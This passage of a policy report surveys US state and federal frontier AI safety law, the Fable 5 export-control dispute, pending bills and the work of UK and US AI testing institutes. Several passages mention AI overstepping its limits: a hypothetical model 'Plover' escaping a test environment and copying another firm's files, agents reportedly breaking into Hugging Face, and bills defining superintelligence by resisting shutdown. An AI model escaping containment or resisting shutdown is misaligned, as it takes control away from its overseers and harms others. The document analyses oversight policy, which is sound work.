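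The biggest difference is that the amended Act creates a standing supervisor, an office inside the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which otherwise regulates banks and insurers. Its authority extends to large AI developers outside finance (Alston & Bird, 2026). The office can write binding rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. California's legislature denied its own officials the power to write such rules on the scope of SB 53. Large developers must also file disclosure statements with the office and pay towards its costs, so New York will have a register of the companies it supervises and money to supervise them.

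Sources differ on New York's new maximum penalty. The tracker BillTrack50 lists $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, the same figures Hochul's office announced when she signed the Act. The law firm Morrison Foerster lists $1 million per violation.

### What Illinois adds, and when

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. (Latham & Watkins (2026) give 7 July, but the Springfield Business Journal dates the ceremony to Monday the 6th.) The act copies California's definitions almost word for word and takes its 72-hour deadline from New York. Reports go to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general.

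From 1 January 2027, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The scheme works as a register rather than a licence. The statement must identify the company, its offices, its main owners and the people to contact, but need not describe the models the company is training. The agency running the scheme will publish a list of the developers that have filed and charge them for its running costs. It can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file. Duties to publish transparency reports and report incidents also begin in 2027, along with protection for whistleblowers.

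From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require developers to publish and follow a framework and to undergo an annual independent audit. It is the first state to require such an audit. The delay makes little difference for the framework, because California already requires the same companies to have one. But for a year, Illinois will not be able to penalise a developer for breaking its framework.

Compliance with a federal standard satisfies more of the law in Illinois than in California. A developer that follows a designated federal standard is deemed to comply with the whole Illinois Act, not just its reporting rules, but the federal standard must also require equivalent independent audits.

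Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the third state with a comprehensive frontier AI law, after California and New York. Connecticut has a narrower law.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^26 FLOP; most duties also require annual revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
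| Duties of large developers | Framework, transparency reports, internal-use summaries, whistleblower channel | Framework, transparency reports, internal-use summaries, disclosure statement and fees | All of California's, plus disclosure statement, fees and annual audit |
| Deadline for reporting critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk |
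| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million (Morrison Foerster: $1 million per violation) | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general; DFS office for certain provisions | Attorney general; emergency management agency for disclosure statements |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit on 1 January 2028 |

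### How three states can set a national standard

A developer sells the same model in every state, so it would gain little by writing separate safety frameworks for Illinois and Texas. A framework on a public website is available to everyone, and an audit for Illinois will examine the framework the company uses everywhere. The strictest rule in any large state therefore tends to become the company's national practice, as happened with California's limits on car emissions.

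A developer could avoid a state's law only by withdrawing from that state. Leaving California would be hard for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which are based there. According to IRMI, an insurance research publisher, New York's law covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state. A Californian firm with customers in Manhattan therefore cannot ignore it. The states have less power over a foreign company that posts its model weights online and has no American staff or assets.

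The governors wanted their laws to influence legislation outside their own states. Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states in his signing statement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) noted that the law came after Congress had failed to impose a moratorium on state AI laws. When Pritzker signed Illinois's law, he said that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling to.

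*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork" of state laws. So far, the three laws are quite similar. A company that reports every incident to all three states within 72 hours meets each state's ordinary deadline, and the remaining differences mostly concern forms, fees and recipients. These differences could grow once New York's office writes its own rules, or if a fourth state departs from the template. Congress could also pass a statute that displaces all three laws.

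### What $1 million means to a covered developer

A company qualifies as a large developer only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million. California's maximum penalty of $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above that threshold, and 0.005% for a developer with revenue of $20 billion.

The EU can fine a company with $20 billion in annual worldwide turnover up to 3% of that turnover, or $600 million. Illinois's maximum penalty for a repeat violation is $3 million, which equals about 79 minutes of the company's sales. If skipping a promised test let the company launch a month early, and the early launch brought in even a small part of a month's revenue, the company would still profit after paying the Illinois penalty.

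The calculation leaves out some risks to the company. California's cap applies to each violation, so a company that skipped a test, hid the fact in its transparency report and failed to report the resulting incident could face three penalties. The statute does not specify whether a breach lasting several months counts once or many times. SB 53 also preserves other legal remedies, so people injured by a model could still sue for damages and use the company's breach of its own framework as evidence of negligence. An attorney general's lawsuit would be public, which may worry a company with large business customers more than the fine does. These pressures are hard to predict, and they work best against a company that cares about its reputation for safety.

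### Too much regulation, or too little?

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, opposed SB 53 unless the legislature amended it further. In a joint letter printed in the committee's 2025 analysis, they called a $1 million penalty excessive for what might be a paperwork error. They wanted at least 60 days to correct mistakes, and more flexibility in the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents because a company may not know all the facts by then. The statute addresses some of these objections by requiring the penalty to reflect the severity of the violation, exempting reasonable statements made in good faith, and letting companies amend incident reports later. But it gives no grace period to a company that misses a deadline by accident, so the company has to rely on the attorney general's judgement.

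The trade groups also argued that a revenue threshold misses small companies with dangerous models, and cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Bommasani and colleagues had cautioned against such thresholds. The letter overstated the gap, since smaller frontier developers still have to report incidents and publish basic information, though they face no penalty for failing to do so. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future and that it might then need another law. Lawmakers had a reason to wait, because a start-up would find the paperwork harder to afford than Google would.

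Another complaint was that a state office collecting assessments of the most dangerous internal models would become an attractive target for spies and criminals. SB 53 limits access to officials who need the information and exempts the reports from public records requests, but neither measure keeps out a capable hacker. Developers send summaries instead of full assessments, which reduces the risk, but a summary containing nothing useful to an attacker might also be of little use to the state.

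The groups objected to special whistleblower rules for one industry and to vague terms such as "specific and substantial danger". Engineers can disagree about what is dangerous, but the general law the groups preferred covers reports of illegal conduct, so it would not protect an employee who warned of a serious danger that no law yet forbids. Such warnings could be the most useful ones, because so few laws apply to frontier AI.

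Critics who find the laws weak point first to how little they prescribe. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called SB 53 "very light-touch" and noted that it sets no particular standards for the disclosures. Each company defines its own danger thresholds and chooses its own safeguards, so a company that follows a poor framework still complies. The laws also give the states no power to halt a launch, whereas the vetoed bill would have allowed a court to do so.

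The duty to comply gives companies a reason to promise less. Brightwater risks a lawsuit if it promises a specific test and skips it, but not if it only promises to consider testing. Lawyers who review a framework for liability are unlikely to make it more precise than the vague voluntary ones that Stelling and colleagues assessed.

Anthropic predicted the opposite in its letter supporting SB 53. It argued that without a law, competition would give developers growing reasons to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes, and that common rules let them compete without doing so. The argument is fair for disclosure, because a rival can no longer save time by publishing nothing. It is much weaker for the precautions themselves, because a developer may still relax its framework as long as it publishes the change and a justification. Anthropic also wrote that the bill would formalise what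 it and many of its competitors already did. For those companies, the law mainly prevents backsliding in secret, while developers that had published little must do more to comply.

Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the Illinois House, defended it by comparing AI with cars, electricity and air travel, the Daily Herald reported. In each case, he said, government built safeguards instead of banning the technology or leaving it alone. The comparison supports the critics at least as well, because American authorities set crash standards for cars and certify aircraft designs before the planes carry passengers, whereas SB 315 lets each developer write its own safety standard and has an auditor check whether it complied.

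The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) replies that lawmakers are right to begin with compulsory disclosure, because detailed rules could not keep up with the technology. Crash standards for cars work because cars change slowly and engineers agree on how to measure a crash, and neither is true of frontier models. But disclosure is only useful as a starting point if someone acts on what it reveals. California's incident reports will reach the public only as anonymised totals, in an annual report that the Office of Emergency Services must start producing in 2027. Until then, legislators deciding whether to require more than disclosure must rely mostly on what the companies themselves publish.

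## What does the US federal government require, and can it override the states?

As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no law written for frontier AI models, and no federal statute requires a developer to register such a model, test it, publish a safety framework or report an incident. The two federal measures aimed at frontier developers, an executive order from June and an accord from September, are voluntary. Federal officials can still disrupt a launch. In June the Department of Commerce used export control law to make Anthropic block foreigners' access to its two newest models, and Anthropic withdrew them from everyone for about 18 days.

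General federal law also applies to developers, as it did in 2023. The June order directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting anyone who uses AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. This fits a criminal who uses an agent to break into a bank's computers much better than it fits Brightwater, the invented developer, whose model Plover escaped from a test environment in May and copied another firm's files. The main computer crime statute generally punishes intentional or knowing access, and nobody at Brightwater intended any.

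### A voluntary review with a secret threshold

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer therefore has to ask the government whether its model is covered, whereas California, New York and Illinois use training compute, which a company can calculate for itself.

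Testing what a model can do is a more direct way to judge its danger than counting the operations used to train it. But the NSA's threshold covers only hacking, so it would not apply to a model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen but was poor at hacking.

The agencies also had to work with developers to design a framework under which a developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer may work with officials to choose those partners, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences. Under section 3(c), nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence or permit for AI models. Brightwater could therefore let officials test Plover in August, learn that it can break into power stations, and still launch it in September. The order would not require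 the company to tell anyone that its engineers had been using the model since April.

The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) still sees the order as a significant change because it is the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release. Another firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), points out that a classified process lets the government widen or narrow its review without telling the public. On 9 September, 28 groups ranging from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right asked Trump to publish the framework. In their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), the groups accept that some details may have to stay secret but object to withholding even the framework's standards and structure. They also fear that rules shared only with the largest companies will favour those companies.

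### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text, in which each company agrees to four "layers of controls and audits":

- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, and make sure that they do not hack into systems
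- empower an internal team to check that these controls work
- have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess them too
- appoint an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the bargain as "police yourselves". According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. The companies will meet to set standards themselves.

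The accord improves on the White House commitments of 2023 by covering training as well as deployment and by adding outside auditors and a board committee. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said it should give people more confidence that the technology will work as intended. Whether it does will depend on what the auditors find and who hears about it, since none of the four commitments requires a company to publish the results. If a company advertised an audit that never took place, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might penalize it for the deceptive claim, but not for skipping the audit. According to the accord itself, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

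### How Commerce got Fable 5 withdrawn

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter barring all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes these as two versions of one model. Fable was on general sale, while Mythos had some safeguards removed and went to a smaller group. The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours.

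A US official confirmed that the Department of Commerce had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Commerce ended the restriction on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, 2026), and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's version, as told by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown that users could get around Fable's safeguards and obtain a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had uncovered only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities,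 which other public models could also find. The company added that the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

Commerce acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a particular export immediately and without public consultation. Officials have used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. Greenberg Traurig knows of no earlier case in which the United States used export controls against a particular frontier model.

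The legal basis for the letter was weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions Commerce cited. One concerns military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, yet the letter applied equally to civilians elsewhere, such as a nurse in Toronto. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

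It is also doubtful that using a model counts as an export. Sending its weights abroad probably would. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can also count, but only if the company "releases" it. Someone who asks Fable a question gets an answer and never sees the weights or the code. Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and it has said that potential access to technology is not a release. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the existing rules plainly covered it.

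Commerce might reply that access leaks the technology, because foreign developers can put millions of questions to a model and train their own on the answers. The Harvard essay argues against this, because the rules on releases to foreigners exclude compiled software even though experts can reverse-engineer it with enough work. Rozenshtein suggests that some individual answers might count as controlled technology, for example if they contained information needed to build a cyberweapon. That would justify blocking those answers more easily than blocking the whole model. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted it.

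A federal authority can therefore stop a frontier model in practice, though perhaps not lawfully. Export control is also a poor tool for making models safer. A company able to verify nationality could have complied fully with the letter and kept selling the model to US citizens and permanent residents. If Fable's safeguards against hacking were inadequate, an American criminal could exploit the weakness as easily as a foreign one.

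The episode also shows how little section 3(c) of the June order protects developers. Commerce imposed a licence requirement ten days after the president disclaimed mandatory licensing. The two actions were legally consistent because the disclaimer applies only to that section, and the order leaves intact agencies' existing powers under other laws.

Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set standards. He notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities, and that it was already in a separate dispute with Anthropic over Pentagon contracts. Without a legal standard, outsiders cannot tell whether the government is acting on safety concerns or out of hostility to the company.

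### Why an executive order cannot void a state law

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides state law that conflicts with it. Congress can state in a statute that states may not regulate a subject, which lawyers call express preemption. Courts can also find implied preemption, for instance if a company cannot obey both laws or if the state law obstructs the purpose of the federal one. Federal agencies can preempt state law by regulation, but only within the powers Congress has given them.

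An executive order instructs federal officials and cannot create a preemption power that Congress has not granted. Since no federal statute regulates safety frameworks, a company can obey California's SB 53 without breaking any federal rule.

Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025, acts against state AI laws indirectly. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes its two main measures. The order required the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, and it makes states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the funding from a federal broadband programme. The task force must persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law.

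The clearest result so far came in Colorado, whose 2024 AI Act dealt with discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. After xAI and the Justice Department sued, Colorado replaced the act with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled. In July the FTC asked for comments on a proposed policy statement that would treat laws like Colorado's as preempted where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

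The order did not stop the states from regulating frontier models. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed the order, and Illinois followed in July.

### Congress and the moratorium

In 2025 supporters of preemption tried to put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" instead.

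In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a narrower compromise, the draft Great American AI Act. It combined federal duties for frontier developers with a three-year ban on state laws about developing AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would still have let states regulate how people use AI. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, objected in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

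On 23 July Obernolte introduced the frontier provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with Trahan as a co-sponsor. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in two House committees. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the bill's three tiers, each of which also carries the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
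|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP | Publish a transparency report for each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in the past 36 months | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; undergo an annual audit; report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
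| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development in the past 36 months | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed independent verifier |

The bill would go further than the state laws. A new official in the Department of Commerce would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which no state has done. Fines could reach $1 million for each day a violation continues, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California.

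The verifiers would judge whether a company's precautions are good enough, as well as whether it kept its promises. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines the standard as precautions adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Companies would at least not write this standard themselves, but it could be very permissive. If a verifier only compared expected values, a model worth $20 billion to society could pass with a one-in-ten chance of causing $100 billion in damage.

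The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. It sets the same casualty and damage thresholds for such a risk as California's law. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

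These rules would have given Anthropic a process for contesting the Fable order, though a provisional order could still have lasted longer than 18 days. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. It is less clear whether Commerce could avoid the procedure by citing another ground, such as foreign military intelligence.

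In return, the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Read literally, the word "new" might exempt laws already in force, but the sponsors' summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets. A court would probably have had to decide whether the clause covered them. The summary does not mention the three-year limit from the June draft.

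### A kill switch and a ban

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two bills focused on stopping AI systems. One, Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to maintain the technical ability to shut their systems down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after a system caused certain catastrophic incidents. Requiring companies to maintain this ability is useful even if no official ever orders a shutdown, because a company that has never practised one may fail at it in an emergency. The Secretary's order would come too late to prevent the first catastrophe and would do little about copies of a model running on other people's computers.

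In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until Congress creates a federal agency to protect the public. The bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without authorisation and to keep running when a human tries to shut it down.

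The ban's effect depends on whether a model must meet one of these criteria or all of them. If unauthorised access alone were enough, the ban could already cover models in use, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. If a model had to meet every criterion, developers might not know that they had built a banned system until it resisted being switched off. The pause avoids part of this problem because it applies earlier, during development. However, it would cause far greater losses if the danger proved remote, and it would not bind developers in China.

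Two other bills would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the companies responsible: the AI Agent Accountability Act, from senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, and Trahan's CLAIM Act.

### What the states asked for, and what the elections changed

On 24 September, a group of state attorneys general asked Congress for "comprehensive federal regulation and safety protocols". *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (Lund, 2026) counts 23 states plus the District of Columbia and American Samoa, but *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes a bipartisan coalition of 26 attorneys general.

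On 22 November, the National Governors Association proposed that the federal government oversee AI risks of national and international scope while states continue to protect consumers, workers and children, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. This division offers only weak support for state frontier laws, because catastrophic risk from frontier models is a national matter by almost any definition. Still, the governors warned against federal overreach and said they would judge any preemption proposal by their own principles of federalism.

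Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November and will take control in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In one exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, though some may have been thinking of electricity prices rather than frontier models. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in the House.

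The elections strengthened Trahan's position. On 19 November she released a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws that protect the public more than the federal law does. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, add that her new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. On 22 November he said that Congress could still pass a bipartisan measure before the end of the year, according to Townhall's *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (2026). Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January must be reintroduced in the next one.

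Trump can also veto whatever the new Congress passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so if every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. A law that imposes strong duties without preempting state laws therefore looks unlikely before 2029 unless Republicans support it in large numbers or Trump changes his mind.

### One national rule, or many?

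At a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argued on the industry's behalf that conflicting state rules cost small businesses most and might drive some services out of certain states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His association estimates that preemption would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the figure rests on the association's own assumptions.

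The argument that differing state laws burden small firms applies better to rules for using AI than to frontier safety rules. Schruers's example of conflicting laws concerned age verification. Small businesses do not train models above 10^26 FLOP, and the three frontier laws barely conflict. The FRONTIER Act would leave state rules for users and deployers in place, so it would remove few of the differences that burden small firms.

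A stronger reason for a national rule is that states lack the means to address some of the risks. They cannot run the NSA's classified tests or negotiate with China, and none of the three frontier laws lets an official halt a launch. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah who opposes broad preemption, accepted in the same debate that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

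States acted because Congress had not, and Fiefia objects that a three-year ban would prevent them from responding to new dangers. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said. Alan Butler of EPIC wants Congress to match the strongest existing state protections and leave courts to resolve any direct conflicts. A weak federal law that fully preempted state laws could protect the public less than no federal law, because it would cancel duties that already bind developers in California.

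Floor preemption avoids that objection but gives industry less of what it wants. Suppose the federal rule required a detailed incident report within five days, while New York still required a brief one within 72 hours. Someone would have to decide which rule protects the public more. If both stayed in force, Brightwater would file two reports, as it would have without the federal law.

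## What do the AI safety institutes test, and what power do they have?

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models, mainly for abilities that could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. The two most active, in the UK and the US, get access to models before release because developers choose to give it. Neither institute can demand access to a model, delay a launch or fine a company. They can only report their findings to the developer, the government and, usually later, the public.

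### The institutes and their changing names

The UK set up its AI Safety Institute, the world's first government-backed one, in November 2023, according to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* (2025). On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI or AISI). Kyle (2025) told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected its focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

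In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute, a research group, criticised AISI's partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory, arguing that frontier models would bring their own security weaknesses into national security work. AISI's research stayed broader than its name suggests. In 2026 it also published work on flattery by chatbots, on whether AI systems admit to being AI, and on whether models would sabotage safety research.

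The American institute belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick recast it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) calls the center "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) expected the center to focus more on the potential of commercial AI while continuing safety testing. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie saw its core mission as unchanged.

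Later events mostly support MacKenzie. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a taskforce that tests models for national security risks and was still expanding under CAISI in May 2026. Its members include Commerce, the NSA and the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security. CAISI's name has since changed again. An Associated Press story of 30 November, WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and puts its budget at about $10 million a year, an eighth of what the UK spends on AISI.

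Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its founding statement (2024) lists them: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator (British press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations*). Members run joint testing exercises and write guidance on good methods, most recently in Seoul in July 2026.

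All three bodies dropped the word "safety" from their names within ten months. Renaming the two national institutes required only an announcement. Kyle informed Parliament ten days after his speech in a written statement headed *AI Security Institute* (2025).

### Access by agreement

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with both institutes as voluntary. AISI has similar partnerships with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. No British or American statute requires developers to sign one, and President Trump's order of June 2026 made the government's classified hacking tests voluntary too. The network itself has no access to models, but one of its members, the European Commission, can compel access under the AI Act.

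An institute can download an open-weight model without the developer's agreement and test it for as long as it likes. But by then the model is already public, so attackers can download it too, and the findings come too late to influence its release.

### Why the UK has an institute but no frontier law

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". By December 2025 the government had introduced no bill, and LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) blamed competing priorities. Debate on the one large data bill of the period turned into a dispute over AI and copyright, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. When Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, he put household concerns first. The Financial Times,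 quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026), wrote that AI had seemed "largely peripheral" to him.

The delay also reflected the policy of successive governments, which left AI to existing regulators, such as those for data protection and communications. A 2024 report from the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, supported that approach, though it acknowledged that these regulators often lacked the money, expertise and powers to deal with AI. The report also urged the government not to turn AISI into a regulator and called instead for an independent body devoted to advancing scientific understanding, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Tony Blair Institute joins forces with leading AI figures at the OII*. The LabourList article takes the opposite view, that AISI has the expertise and should enforce a ban on superintelligence.

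The argument for separating testing from enforcement is that a developer may be more open with a body that only tests its models than with one that can also fine it. Staff of Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta helped develop the Blair report, and those companies have an obvious interest in whether the roles are separated. But this argument only concerns where to put the regulator. A separate authority could act on AISI's findings, and the UK has not created one.

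In September 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill drafted by the campaign group ControlAI to ban artificial superintelligence. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill defines superintelligence as a system that can seriously damage British security because it can displace, circumvent or neutralise the human authorities. Enforcing the ban would require proving that a system has this ability before the system uses it, and nobody yet has a test for that. The bill was scheduled for a second reading on 13 November, but it lacked government backing, and bills from individual members rarely become law.

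A cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions in late November changed the government's tone. On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI was at a "tipping point". He wants the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027, and he announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. His guardrails include openness from developers, quick reporting of incidents and checks by independent experts. In the UK, he offered companies AISI's help with evaluation and, in the words of 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, "asked" them to be transparent and responsible.

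### How an evaluation works

Before an evaluation, the developer supplies a version of the model, sometimes an unfinished one, and may agree to switch off the filters that block dangerous requests. AISI asks for this in cyber tests because working filters would hide what the model can do. The testing period can be short. AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, and OpenAI launched the model in the middle of the month, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* (2026).

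Testers then need tasks that resemble the harm they worry about. The simplest cyber tasks are puzzles in which the model must exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden text. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes 95 such tasks at four levels of difficulty. Puzzles test one skill at a time, but a real intruder must chain dozens of steps across many machines. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that the institute therefore moved from public puzzles to custom-built "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks with realistic layouts and a mix of operating systems.

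A model may score poorly only because the testers did not draw out its full ability. Doing so, which specialists call elicitation, requires suitable tools, several attempts and a large budget of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. In April AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt on its ranges, and the best model was still improving when it reached the limit. GPT-6.2 Astra later used 73 million tokens in its median run, at a cost of $168. An attacker could easily afford more tokens than AISI allowed, so each score applies only to the budget used in the test.

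Testers interpret the results by comparing them with human work. AISI estimates that its best-known range would take people about 20 hours, but this would be a firmer estimate if the institute had paid a few experts to try the range and timed them. Puzzles are rated by the experience they require, and a person might need up to ten years in the field for an "expert" task, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*.

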